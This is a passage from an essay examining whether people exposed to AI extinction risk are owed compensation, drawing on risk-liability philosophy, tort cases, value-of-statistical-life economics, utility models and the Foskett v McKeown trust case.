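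The philosopher David McCarthy's theory is more useful to the risk-bearing argument because it ties compensation to the risk itself. *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* (Handfield and Pisciotta 2005) explains and defends it. McCarthy holds that people have a right not to have others impose risks of harm on them, and that anyone who infringes this right has, roughly, a duty to compensate them. The compensation must make the prospects of the people put at risk as good as they would have been without the risk.

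There are two main ways to compensate someone for a risk. A person who exposes you to a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 can pay you $10 immediately, or guarantee to pay you the full $100 if you lose it. If you are lucky, the guarantee pays you nothing, but it has still compensated you because your prospects never got worse. This would explain why people don't usually expect payment after a near miss. If a speeding driver with good insurance narrowly misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian already had the benefit of such a guarantee.

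But this works only if money can make up for the harm. Handfield and Pisciotta describe a hospital visitor, Jones, whom researchers accidentally expose to radiation. The exposure slightly raises her chance of an incurable cancer, and nobody will know for some time whether she will get it. If she does, no sum is likely to be enough. But she might have accepted so small a risk in advance for a moderate sum, and the researchers can pay her that sum now. The sleeper is like Jones, except that a one-in-six chance of death is so large that perhaps no sum would have persuaded her to accept it.

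Under this theory, many of the debts we incur by imposing small risks on each other would cancel out, so we wouldn't all have to pay each other constantly. Suppose each of ten drivers imposes a 5% chance of a $200 injury on each of the other nine. Each driver owes the others $90 in total and is owed $90 by them. The debts of AI developers don't cancel out in this way, because the girl in Azerbaijan exposes them to no comparable danger.

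I think McCarthy's theory gives the second premise its best support. It doesn't require risk to be a harm, and it explains why the sleeper could have a claim when most people who narrowly escape an accident don't. Its weakest point is the inference that infringing a right creates a duty to compensate. It isn't obviously wrong to think that the housemate owes only an apology, and perhaps deserves punishment.

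### Fear

Danger can harm people by frightening them, even if nothing else happens. In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asks why a society should forbid people to break each other's arms, rather than allow it if they pay full compensation. Part of his answer is that everyone would be afraid of being next, even if they were sure of being paid. An attacker could compensate the person whose arm he broke, but nobody would compensate the people who feared an attack but were never attacked. Nozick takes this as a reason to prohibit such attacks.

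He also considers allowing a risky activity if those responsible pay everyone they endanger, whether or not harm follows. He finds this most plausible if exposing someone to a risk already violates their rights, perhaps because it frightens them. In a footnote, he wonders whether the person creating the risk could hand out tranquillisers instead.

The footnote shows why fear is a poor basis for the risk-bearing argument. Many people are worried about AI, according to polls, and someone who has spent years in dread has a better claim to have lost something than the sleeper does. But if compensation were paid for fear, the girl in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would get nothing, and an anxious person in California would get more than a calm neighbour who faced the same danger. Developers could even reduce what they owed by hiding the risk. As Rowe notes, fear is a separate harm from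 the risk that causes it, so paying people for their fear would not compensate them for being exposed to the risk.

### What courts and legislatures pay for

Courts have usually been unwilling to award compensation for exposure to risk alone. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry 2023, a different Perry) cites a series of scholars who treat harm as a general requirement of tort law, the law of private wrongs such as negligence. Two American cases about toxic exposure show how the requirement works.

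In *Ayers v. Jackson Township* (1987), chemicals from a town's landfill had polluted the wells of 339 people in New Jersey. The state's highest court let them keep about $8.2 million for regular medical tests to catch disease early, as well as damages for the disruption of living almost two years without running water. But it refused to pay them for their increased risk of disease, which they had not been able to quantify. The tests and the disruption were real burdens even for residents who never became ill.

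Michael Buckley, the claimant in *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), had worked in asbestos dust beneath Grand Central Terminal. He was healthy, but expert evidence put his added risk of death from asbestos at between 1% and 5%, which is similar to some estimates of extinction risk from AI. The US Supreme Court refused to compensate him for his distress unless he developed symptoms, and it refused him a lump sum for medical tests. It was partly concerned that tens of millions of people might have had some contact with dangerous substances, and that paying all of them could leave less money for those who became seriously ill.

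Scheuerman, in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, describes American courts as "intractably divided" over claims for products with dangerous defects that have not yet injured anyone. Scheuerman thinks people should not be able to recover damages for exposure to risk alone, whether we judge the law by its consequences or its justice. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, reaches a similar conclusion about risks measured as frequencies (the share of people in a group who come to harm), provided that liability requires harm.

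Some courts base the size of a payment on a probability. If a doctor carelessly reduces a patient's chance of recovery from 40% to 10%, the patient may be able to claim for the lost 30 percentage points. Sebok treats the slow spread of such "loss of a chance" claims as a sign that the intuition behind Oberdiek's work is deeply held. But these patients have normally failed to recover. Courts use the probability to help decide how much of an actual misfortune the doctor should pay for, and a patient who got better would have no claim.

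The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act has a similar limit. Congress extended it in 2025 to more places, including all of New Mexico and communities near nuclear waste in four other states, but people who lived under the fallout and stayed healthy still get only the apology. Those who became ill do not have to prove that radiation caused their illness, because such proof may be impossible. In an example from Handfield and Pisciotta, a pollutant adds 5 percentage points to a background cancer risk of 10%. It will cause about a third of the cancers in a large group, but no patient can prove that theirs is one of them.

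These laws are evidence against the second premise, but weaker evidence than they first appear, because many of the reasons for refusing to pay for exposure are practical. People who become ill can claim later, and paying healthy people now may leave too little money for those claims. After a successful AI transition, there will be no later victims of extinction to reserve money for, so the practical reasons largely disappear. The philosophical objection that the survivors have lost nothing still applies.

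### When nobody would be left to pay

Someone who creates a danger can usually answer demands for advance payment by promising compensation if anything goes wrong. If the victim dies, the money can go to the family, as it does under the radiation act. But human extinction would leave no family, court or company, so the guarantee in McCarthy's theory is worthless here, and more insurance can't make it reliable.

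A common fund would not help either. Handfield and Pisciotta suggest that risk-takers could each contribute the expected cost of the harm they might do, and that the money could go to whoever is hurt. This can work for drivers because only some of them have accidents in any year. Extinction would kill everybody or nobody, so there would never be both victims and someone left to pay them.

Compensation for extinction risk must therefore be compensation for exposure, so anyone who accepts McCarthy's duty can't fulfil it in the usual way, by promising to pay the victims. It doesn't follow that people are owed compensation, since some harms can't be compensated. The Risk Compensation Principle of Bostrom and colleagues relies on a similar point. Although they speak of "probabilistic harm", the principle could rest on the unfairness of leaving someone with worse prospects for other people's benefit,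 without the disputed idea that risk is itself a harm.

Compensation could be paid now or after a safe transition. If people receive money now, they can all enjoy it for as long as they live, including those whom AI may later kill. A binding promise of later payment can also improve everyone's prospects today, but it has to be larger to have the same expected value, because it pays out only if people survive. If the chance of extinction is 5%, the promised payment has to be about 5% larger than an immediate one, and if the chance is 50%, it has to be twice as large. It is less strange that only survivors can collect if the promise is meant to compensate everyone for bearing the risk, rather than to compensate the dead for their deaths.

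A payment first promised after the danger has passed can't improve anyone's prospects during it, but it may still be late payment of a debt. An insurer that covers a house for a year keeps the premium even if there is no fire, and survivors could likewise say that their good luck doesn't cancel what others owed them for the risk. But survivors have no contract like the insurer's, so their claim depends on there having been a duty to pay them in the first place, which people who reject McCarthy's theory deny.

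Compensation may also seem the wrong remedy. Suppose the housemate leaves money by the bed after pulling the trigger. We would not think any amount entitled her to do it again the next night. When money can't repair a harm, courts often order people to stop causing it instead of letting them continue and pay. Extinction is clearly such a harm. If AI developers have no right to impose the risk, their first duty is to stop imposing it, even if they promise people galaxies in return.

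Prevention can also keep the people most in need of help alive, which compensation cannot do. Even a small reduction in the chance of extinction saves millions of lives in expectation. Funding independent tests of AI systems would be the nearest equivalent to the medical tests in *Ayers*, because it could help detect a problem while there was still time to act. For the girl in Azerbaijan, this might be worth much more than a larger payment that she would receive only if she survived.

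But the case for prevention doesn't defeat the claim to compensation. If the housemate should never have picked up the gun, that is hardly a reason to excuse her afterwards. Stopping protects people from future danger but doesn't compensate them for the danger they have already been through. It also isn't certain that developers should stop. Some people think the expected benefits of advanced AI justify a certain amount of risk, and if they are right, it may be wrong to eliminate the risk entirely. The girl would still bear what remains without having agreed to it, and fairness could still require that she get something in return.

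The second premise is therefore defensible if it allows that some survivors are owed more than others. If the payment is redress for violating people's rights, those who freely accepted the risk have little or no claim to it, because they waived that right. If it is the amount that would have persuaded each person to accept the risk beforehand, an enthusiast who would have accepted it for nothing is owed nothing. The girl in Azerbaijan has a claim on either basis, but an engineer who was glad to take the gamble probably does not.

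## How much compensation a risk of extinction would call for

The girl in Azerbaijan never had a chance to say how much she would accept for bearing the risk of AI, so anyone who wants to compensate her has to estimate the amount. The third premise of the risk-bearing argument is that this amount is large on a cosmic scale. If we apply economists' standard method of pricing small chances of death to extinction, the total is far more than humanity could pay today, but the resources of a single star could cover it almost at once.

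### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year in return for $1,000. On average, one of them will die, and together they receive $10 million. Economists call this $10 million the workers' "value of a statistical life". The name is misleading, because none of them would agree to certain death for that sum. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* explains that researchers usually calculate the figure by dividing what people will pay for a small reduction in risk by the size of the reduction.

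Governments use the figure to decide how much to spend on safety. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts it at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026) disputes the wage evidence behind such figures. It also quotes a press report that in January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the lives saved by limits on two widespread air pollutants.

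At $10 million per life, a 10% risk of death comes to $1 million per person. For 8.2 billion people, the total is $8.2 quadrillion, or nearly 70 years of world output if output is about $120 trillion a year.

The $8.2 quadrillion debt is tiny compared with the value of a star's energy. The Sun gives off about 3.8×10²⁶ watts, so at ten cents per kilowatt-hour it emits that much worth of energy in less than a thousandth of a second. Selling so much energy would make the price collapse, but even at a billionth of ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the Sun's output would cover the whole debt in about nine days.

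This calculation applies the American value of a statistical life to everyone. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* notes that most of the research concerns high-income countries, and *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card* holds that each country's figure should reflect how that country values risk. If the value of a statistical life is proportional to income, a 10% risk is worth about twelve years of each person's income, and the world total falls to about $1.4 quadrillion.

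The girl in Azerbaijan would then get far less than a Californian for the same danger. This makes some sense when a government is spending its own citizens' money, since a poor country that spent as much on road safety as a rich one would have to give up schools and hospitals. It is much harder to defend when somebody else created the danger and owes the money. But even the more generous total is worth far less than a galaxy.

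### Why the price fails for large risks

The value of a statistical life is a marginal rate, so it holds only for very small changes in risk. Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, derives a formula for larger changes. In one of his examples, a person has $60,000, a value of a statistical life of $10 million, and a 1% chance of dying this year. Multiplying that value by the risk implies that the person would pay $100,000 to remove the risk, which is more than they have. If the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to wealth, the formula gives $48,600.

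For added risks, multiplication instead gives too low a payment. The same formula gives about $1,000 for an extra risk of one in 10,000 and about $11,000 for one in 1,000, both close to what multiplication gives. For one in 100, the formula gives about $260,000, more than double the result of multiplication. For one in ten, multiplication gives $1 million and the formula gives about $2.6 trillion.

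The payment grows so quickly for two reasons. First, as people get richer, each extra dollar does them less good and their lives become more valuable to them. Second, only survivors can use the money, so it has to do them more good as death becomes more likely.

The $2.6 trillion figure is no more trustworthy than the $1 million. The calculation applies the formula far beyond the evidence, since *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic* describes even a change in risk of one in 100 as several orders of magnitude larger than those American regulators typically consider. It also measures the payment against $60,000, but a person could spend the payment over a lifetime, so what matters is how much it could improve the rest of their life. If we start from $2 million, roughly what an average American consumes in 40 years, the same formula gives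 a payment of only about $1.4 million for a 10% risk.

In an essay in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), the decision analyst Ronald Howard imagines someone offering you money to swallow a black pill that will kill you painlessly with probability p. You might accept $1,000 for a one in 10,000 chance of death. But in Howard's model, there is a probability of death above which no payment is enough. He also held that only you, or an agent you appoint, may ethically use the method on your behalf, so a company could not use it to work out your price and then give you the pill without your consent.

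In *Trying to Value a Life* (1978), the philosopher John Broome rejected the practice of pricing risk, arguing that no finite sum can compensate people for their own deaths because money is no use to the dead. People accept a finite sum for a risk of death only because they don't know whether they will be among the victims. Suppose a government plans a project that will kill some people, and a computer has put their names in a sealed box. Those people would refuse every offer if the government opened the box, but it can buy their agreement cheaply by leaving the box closed. Broome considered this an unfair use of their ignorance.

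The government in Broome's example knows that somebody will die. With a risk of extinction, either everyone dies or nobody does, so it is less clear that anyone is exploiting a victim's ignorance. Broome's alternative, which is to value the project once its effects are known, doesn't support the survivors' claim either, because if nobody dies they have lost nothing. Linnerooth (1982), in *Murdering Statistical Lives...?*, defends pricing deaths in advance when the risks are small, but agrees with Broome that it goes wrong when they are large. Putting a figure on the survivors' claim therefore requires assessing their prospects before the outcome is known, as McCarthy's theory does, with a method that can handle large risks.

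### How much richer the survivors would have to be

Such a method can measure compensation without using dollar amounts. Suppose the transition has a probability p of killing everyone, and lifespans stay the same if it doesn't. Let k be the factor by which your consumption would have to rise, if everyone survives, to make your prospects as good as they would have been without the risk.

To answer this, we need a utility function, which measures how good a year of life is at each level of consumption. Let death count as zero, and let c₀ be what you would consume each year without the risk. One common choice is

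u(c) = v + ln(c/c₀).

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If v is 5, a year of life is worth five times what you consume in a year. The logarithm (ln) means that each doubling of consumption does the same amount of good, whether you start poor or rich.

Without the risk, a year is worth v. With it, you have a probability 1 − p of surviving to enjoy years worth v + ln k. The payment exactly compensates you if

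(1 − p)(v + ln k) = v, which gives k = exp(vp/(1 − p)).

With v = 5 and a 10% risk, k is about 1.7, so someone who would otherwise have consumed $20,000 a year needs about $35,000. At a 50% risk, k is 148, and at 90% it is 3.5×10¹⁹.

On the logarithmic curve, there is no limit to how good a year can be. Many economists prefer curves that level off, such as

u(c) = v + 1 − c₀/c.

This gives the same value to ordinary life and to a small rise in consumption, but no amount of wealth can make a year worth more than v + 1. The factor is now k = 1/(1 − vp/(1 − p)), which is 2.25 at a 10% risk. It grows without limit as the risk approaches one in six, which is the risk the sleeper faced when her housemate pulled the trigger. At that risk, even infinite wealth only just compensates you, because a five-in-six chance of years worth 6 equals the certainty of years worth 5, and above it no amount is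 enough.

| Risk of extinction | Factor on the logarithmic curve | Factor on the bounded curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 5% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 16% | 2.6 | 21 |
| 20% | 3.5 | no amount is enough |
| 50% | 148 | no amount is enough |
| 70% | about 117,000 | no amount is enough |
| 90% | 3.5×10¹⁹ | no amount is enough |

For a 5% risk, the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, a 30% to 40% rise in consumption would be enough compensation. Economies growing at 2% a year per person achieve that in less than 20 years.

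Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, or roughly 2,400 watts per person. If consumption rose in proportion to energy use, the 148-fold rise for a 50% risk would take less than a fiftieth of the sunlight that strikes the Earth. Giving each person a star would raise consumption about 10²³-fold, which on the logarithmic curve is the right compensation for a risk of about 91%. The smallest equal share of the cosmos, a hundred million stars each, is the right compensation for a risk of about 93.5%.

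On the bounded curve, the range is far narrower. The right payment is finite but more than a million times ordinary consumption only if the risk is below one in six by less than about one part in seven million. If the risk is any higher, no payment is enough, while a much smaller payment is enough at almost any lower risk.

Bearing a risk is therefore a poor basis for claiming an astronomical reward. The compensation owed depends on how much the danger worsened people's prospects, not on the size of the universe. A 10% risk calls for the same compensation whether success opens up one empty planet or a billion galaxies, though the larger prize would make it easier to provide.

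Bostrom suggested that future technology might let people go on benefiting from enormous wealth. If it did, a galaxy would be worth more to its owner, but the owner would also need less compensation. If every extra unit of consumption did as much good as the last, the factor would be 1 + vp/(1 − p), which is about 1.6 for a 10% risk and only 46 for a 90% risk.

Even if no amount is enough, it doesn't follow that the debtor should hand over everything, galaxies included. On the bounded curve, a thousandfold rise in consumption brings 99.9% of the benefit of infinite wealth. The remaining galaxies would do almost nothing to pay off the debt, and other people might have much better uses for them. Broome makes a related point about roses. If no number of roses could make up for a day of rain, we would conclude that roses are a poor way to measure large losses, not that fine weather is infinitely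 valuable.

The value of v is uncertain too. *Welfare economics of managing an epidemic* cites studies that value a year of life at 6, 3.5 or 3 years of consumption. This range makes little difference for a 10% risk on the logarithmic curve, where the factor is 1.4 if v is 3 and 1.9 if v is 6. But for a 90% risk, the factor is about 5×10¹¹ if v is 3 and 3×10²³ if v is 6, so the size of the payment depends heavily on v.

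### Jones's models of tolerable risk

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, studied the reverse question of how much extinction risk a given reward would justify. In his first model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it adds a 1% chance of extinction. A year of life is initially worth six years of consumption, based on a life-year value of $250,000 and annual consumption of about $40,000.

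If using the AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, the best choice on the logarithmic curve is to use it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. On the bounded curve, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2%, the best choice on either curve is not to start. Jones made up the 1% and 2% figures to illustrate the trade-off.

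Jones's second model is closer to the question of compensation. In it, people face a single risk at the start, and the break-even risk is the level at which the reward exactly makes up for the danger. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. If AI raises growth to 10%, the break-even risk is 35% on a nearly logarithmic curve, 4.9% on the bounded curve, and 1.9% on a curve that levels off faster still. If AI immediately makes consumption infinite, the three figures are 93%, 7.1% and 2.6%. So on the bounded curve, infinite consumption makes up for little more risk than 10% growth does.

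The 7.1% is lower than the table above would suggest because people would have become richer without AI too, and extinction would also take that future from them. This halves the bounded curve's ceiling, which would otherwise be one in seven, or about 14%, when a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Houlden (2024), in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, also finds that economic growth without AI weakens the case for accepting high risks. However, if AI also halves the death rate, the 4.9% rises to 29%, because extra years of life compensate for a risk of death better than money does.

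Much therefore depends on which curve is right. Jones finds the logarithmic one unappealing because it implies that infinite consumption would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. Hammitt reviews estimates of people's aversion to financial risk. The lowest are about what the logarithmic curve implies, and many are much higher. But he also reports that in most studies the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to income or more slowly. This fits the logarithmic curve better, since on the bounded one that value would rise roughly with the square of income. Neither kind of evidence comes from people a million times richer than anyone today, so neither can settle what a galaxy would be worth to someone that rich.

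In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones values a life at $10 million, which implies that an American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. That is more than a year's output per person. By comparison, the United States lost nearly 4% of a year's output through its response to Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

Jones's main example assumes a 1% risk of extinction that arrives in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending one full year's output would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Because these inputs are very uncertain, Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output a year, but in a third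 of the simulations it was zero, generally because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

A debt worth far less than a star can still justify an enormous effort now. Someone can doubt that the girl in Azerbaijan is owed a galaxy and still think that governments spend far too little on keeping her alive.

### Ways to make the debt larger

Defenders of the third premise could object that these methods overlook that people usually demand more money to accept a loss than they would pay to avoid it. Their wealth limits what they would pay, but not what they would demand. If people have a right not to bear the risk, the amount they would demand is the relevant one, because they shouldn't have to buy their safety from those who threaten it.

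The gap between what a person would give up to remove a risk and what they would need to accept it grows with the risk. On the logarithmic curve with v = 5, a person would give up 39% of their consumption to remove a 10% risk, but would need 74% more consumption to accept it. They would give up 92% to remove a 50% risk, but would need 148 times their current consumption to accept it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use the same kind of curve and find that it would be worth giving up 70% or more of yearly consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Their figure is higher partly because they compare extinction with a life of indefinite prosperity.

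This is a good objection to using what people would pay, but it is no reason to raise the factor k, which already measures what they would demand. Real people may be more reluctant than the formula implies. If they demanded ten times as much for a 10% risk, they would need about 17 times their ordinary consumption, which would still take only a tiny fraction of one star's energy.

A deeper objection is that people care about more than their own lives. Jones's models treat a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to 10% of people dying, but Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse. If everyone dies, your children die too, and nobody comes after them. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should count what present people would pay to protect both themselves and humanity's long-term prospects.

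In Jones's 2025 model, giving weight to one future generation as large as the present one triples what is at stake, and the best level of spending rises from 15.8% of output to 29.5%. Tripling the stakes in the compensation calculation means raising v from 5 to 15. For a 10% risk, this raises the logarithmic factor from 1.7 to 5.3. On the bounded curve, the highest risk that any payment can compensate for falls from one in six to one in 16, so no payment is enough for a 10% risk. Counting descendants therefore makes some modest debts impossible to pay, but it rarely produces a debt of a few galaxies.

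On the logarithmic curve, a hundred million stars would be the right compensation for a 10% risk of extinction if a person valued humanity's survival more than a hundred times as much as their own life. Some people may sincerely value it that much, but they have little reason to want the stars in their own name. If what they care about is whether humanity survives and flourishes, the best compensation might be to use those stars well for everyone, including people born later.

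The last way to enlarge the debt is to charge interest, which makes it astronomical only if it goes unpaid for a very long time. At 5% a year, $1 million becomes about $4 million after 30 years, $130 million after a century, and more than 10²⁷ dollars after a thousand years. But a successful transition would probably let the debtors pay within a few decades. An economy also can't grow at 5% a year for thousands of years within a finite supply of matter and energy, so a debt growing at that rate would eventually exceed all the resources within reach.

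A better version of this argument says the payment was due before the transition. If AI developers had given everyone $1 million then, people could have invested it in AI companies and shared in the gains. Paying them afterwards would deprive them of that chance, and ordinary interest might not make up for it. But the developers could never have paid so much, because the $8.2 quadrillion is about 16 times the world's private wealth of roughly $500 trillion. A new company that can't afford to pay its first employees properly often gives them shares instead. If developers owed the public shares rather than cash, people would hold a fraction of whatever the transition produced, and the value of that fraction would grow with the gains.

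## Whether people whose lives were staked own part of the winnings

Suppose your cousin takes $100 from your desk without asking, bets it on a horse at 50 to 1 and wins $5,000. He puts the $100 back and adds $20 to compensate you for the risk. You would probably think he still owed you something. He won with your money, so at least part of the winnings seems to be yours.

Defenders of the risk-bearing argument can say that paying people a fixed sum for the danger of AI is like putting back the $100. They argue that because developers gambled with living people's lives, those people have a claim to a fraction of the winnings, or a staked share. The debt then grows with the winnings. A millionth of the lower estimate of cosmic resources, divided equally, comes to about 120 stars for each living person, whereas a fixed payment for a 10% risk might not even double their consumption. Almost any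 staked share would therefore make the third premise true.

### The stolen insurance premiums

The best legal support for this idea comes from *Foskett v McKeown* (2000), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. About 220 people had paid £2.6 million for plots of land in Portugal. Until they received their plots, the money was supposed to stay in trust, so it still belonged to them. Nobody developed the land, and the money disappeared. Timothy Murphy, who helped run the scheme, had used £20,440 of it to pay two of the five annual premiums on his life insurance. He had paid the first two with his own money, and the source of the remaining one was in dispute. After he killed himself in 1991, the insurer paid just over £1 million, nine-tenths of it for his three children.

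The children argued that the buyers should get back at most £20,440 with interest. The buyers wanted at least 40% of the payout, because their money had paid two of the five premiums. That share was about £400,000, nearly twenty times what Murphy had taken. The Court of Appeal ordered a refund with interest, but the House of Lords voted three to two to award the buyers a proportional share. Lord Browne-Wilkinson, who voted with the majority, had sided with the children until he read a colleague's draft judgment.

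The majority treated the case as one about property. When someone uses your property to buy something else, you can often trace it into the new thing and claim that instead. In an example from the legal scholar Whayman, someone buys a vase with £50 of their own money and £50 of another person's, and the other person can claim a proportionate share of the vase. If the vase sells for £10,000, that share is worth £5,000. If the vase turns out to be a fake, the other person can ask for the £50 back instead.

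Tang (2001), in a case note titled *Foskett v McKeown*, explains that the buyers did not have to show that their money had increased the payout. It had not, because the insurer would have paid the same sum without the last two premiums. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that the parties' rights were "fixed when the relevant premiums were paid when the future was unknown". If the same is true of AI, people acquire their share when developers endanger them, and they do not have to show that the danger made the winnings bigger. The majority also did not see the buyers' windfall or the children's innocence as a reason to reject the claim. People whose lives were staked might therefore be able to claim their share even from those who did nothing wrong but were given their stars by someone who did.

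The two dissenting judges compared the stolen premiums to stolen money spent on maintaining a house. The owner of the money can recover it, but gets a share of the house only if the work raised its value. They thought fairness favoured the children, because the buyers' money had added nothing to the payout. The vote was close, but *Tracing Trust Funds into Insurance Proceeds* (Mitchell 1997) found many American decisions on the same problem, most of which also favoured a proportional share when trust money had paid some of the premiums.

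### The gains from a forced exchange

People might have a claim to more than a fixed payment even if they can't show that any of their property was used to acquire the stars. Nozick objects to letting people violate others' rights as long as they pay full compensation, which is enough to leave the victim no worse off than before. One of his reasons is the fear this would cause. Another is that the person who forced the exchange would get all the gains from it.

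Suppose a company could save $1 million by running a pipe across your field, and you would have accepted as little as $10,000 to allow it. If the company had asked, you would have settled on a price between the two. If it lays the pipe without asking and then pays you $10,000, it keeps the other $990,000. Nozick argues that nobody has given a good reason why every exchange should happen at the price one side likes best. He contrasts full compensation, here the $10,000, with "market compensation", the price the two sides would have agreed on beforehand, which is usually higher.

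The formulas for pricing a risk of extinction all aim at full compensation. The factor k, by which consumption would have to rise, is therefore the least a person would accept for bearing the risk, and the rest of the gains go to somebody else. If Nozick is right, k sets only the minimum owed to people alive at the transition, and they may have a claim to much more.

How much more is hard to say. Nozick has no theory of a fair price, and he thinks the only accurate way to find out what people would have agreed on is to let them negotiate. For AI, 8.2 billion people would have had to negotiate, and if each had a veto, one person could hold out for half the cosmos and they would probably never reach an agreement. When governments need land for a railway, they avoid this problem by taking the land and paying the owners what it is worth, usually without a share of the railway's profits. But losing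 a field is much less serious than risking your life, so this precedent doesn't show that full compensation is enough for AI.

People might also have bargained for lower risk instead of stars. Suppose someone faces a 10% risk of extinction and will get a hundred million stars if everyone survives. On the logarithmic curve, with a year of life worth five years of consumption, this person would give up more than half the stars to lower the risk to 9%. On the bounded curve, they would keep only enough to live at about 15 times their ordinary consumption. Someone that rich loses far more by dying than by giving up most of their wealth. A real negotiation would therefore have led largely to slower and more careful development, which no later payment can provide.

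### Endangered lives and spent money

The buyers in *Foskett* could trace their money from the trust account to the premiums, the policy and the payout. Endangered lives can't be traced to stars in this way, because developers don't exchange anyone's life for a galaxy, and the survivors still have their lives afterwards. Murphy also used the buyers' money to pay premiums, whereas AI developers have no similar use for the danger. They would gladly build the same system safely if it cost no more.

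A closer comparison is with someone who secretly uses your house as security for a loan, makes a fortune with the borrowed money and then repays the loan. You never lost the house, but you could have, and the bank would not have made the loan without it. You could reasonably demand the fee a willing guarantor would have charged, and perhaps part of the fortune too. But this comparison also fails, because nobody lent AI developers anything with other people's lives as security.

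In a footnote, Nozick considers whether full compensation might be enough when someone damages a thing as a side effect rather than using it as a resource. He rejects the idea because people also buy and sell places to put side effects. A factory that dumps its waste on your land saves the cost of disposing of it properly, and you could have charged for the use of the land. Similarly, a company that skips safety work to win a race saves time and money by making everyone else less safe.

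This is a good reply, but it greatly reduces what there is to share. You could claim part of what the factory saved by dumping, but hardly part of everything it ever produced. If developers could have made AI safe by taking ten more years, they gained only those ten years by taking the risk, and nearly all the stars would still have been there after the delay. A claim to a fraction of everything makes sense only if there was no safe way to reach the stars, and nobody knows whether that is true.

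Taking winnings away from a gambler is also different from giving them to the people the gambler endangered. Imagine a bus driver who races another bus for a $1 million bet, with fifty passengers aboard, and wins without hurting anyone. Most people would want the driver to give up the money. It is less obvious that the passengers own it, since a court could spend it on road safety instead. If AI developers were wrong to gamble with everyone's lives, perhaps they shouldn't keep the stars, but the stars could then go to anyone, including people born much later.

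### Who owns the prize, and in what shares

A bookmaker owns the money at stake and has agreed to pay the winner, but nobody owns the stars or has agreed to hand them over. If the developers have no right to the stars, living people can't get one by claiming part of what the developers own. Perhaps all people own the stars in common, but then survivors have a share because they are human, and the risk they bore doesn't increase it.

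People whose lives were staked could more plausibly own a share of things that developers do own, such as their companies and AI systems. If the profits later paid for probes that settled other galaxies, the survivors' claim might extend to those galaxies. But they would have to share them with everyone else who had helped pay for the probes. Most survivors would also have done nothing to help reach the galaxies, unlike sailors who earn part of a ship's value by rescuing it.

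Extinction would also prevent all later people from existing. Some philosophers think that coming into existence can benefit a person, and on that view future people had something at stake too. If they get equal shares, people alive at the transition are a tiny minority of the people with a share. Bostrom estimates that an average star could sustain ten billion people. With that many around every star, each person would get a ten-billionth of a star's output. For a star like the Sun, that is still about 1,900 times the energy all of humanity uses today. But everyone else would get the same amount, so it doesn't support a special claim for people alive at the transition.

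Other philosophers deny that people who don't exist yet can have a stake in anything. If the gamble fails, the people who are never born won't exist to have missed out. The buyers in *Foskett* had their money before Murphy took it, whereas someone not yet conceived has nothing to take. This is a reasonable way to limit staked shares to the living, though future people could still have other claims to the same resources, such as need.

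Even if all these problems have answers and the living do hold a staked share, we would still need to know what fraction it is. The House of Lords could count premiums, but lives and money have no common unit. If we use a value of a statistical life of $10 million, the lives of 8.2 billion people come to $82 quadrillion. That is over 160 times the world's private wealth, so lives would make up more than 99% of the total stake even if people had invested all of that wealth in AI. But the value of a statistical life only makes sense for small risks, and this calculation applies it far beyond them.

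It also divides the prize by how much each person stood to lose, whereas the judges in *Foskett* divided the payout by how much each side had paid in. By that measure, people who were merely in danger get nothing, because they contributed nothing. The analogy can therefore support almost any share from nothing to nearly everything. Even a millionth would give every living person more than a hundred stars, so an argument that leaves open whether the share is a millionth or zero is too weak to establish the third premise. This objection doesn't affect Nozick's point that full compensation is only a minimum, but that point doesn't determine a fraction either.

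### Letting everyone invest

Investors already have an agreed right to something like a share of the winnings. A company's shareholders own whatever remains after it has paid its workers, lenders and suppliers. They can lose all the money they invested if the company fails, and there is no limit to what they can gain if it succeeds. They have a right to these gains because they chose to risk their money on those terms. People who live next to a chemical plant also bear a risk, but that doesn't make them shareholders.

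AI makes this arrangement look less fair. AI could kill shareholders and everyone else alike, but if AI goes well, only the shareholders own the residual. One possible remedy is to let everybody buy shares. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop human-level AI, with investors from all over the world, stronger corporate governance and a framework of government rules. Governments would also promise not to seize the companies.

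Bostrom doesn't present the proposal as compensation for risk. One of its main purposes is to give powerful people and rival countries a financial reason to support the leading companies instead of seizing or sabotaging them. In a preamble to a later version, Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo", though existing arrangements only partly match it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #132 Part 2*, is more doubtful. Mowshowitz accepts that Google, at least, has widely distributed shares, but asks how anyone would make them secure, and thinks the conditions about corporate governance and government rules are not met.

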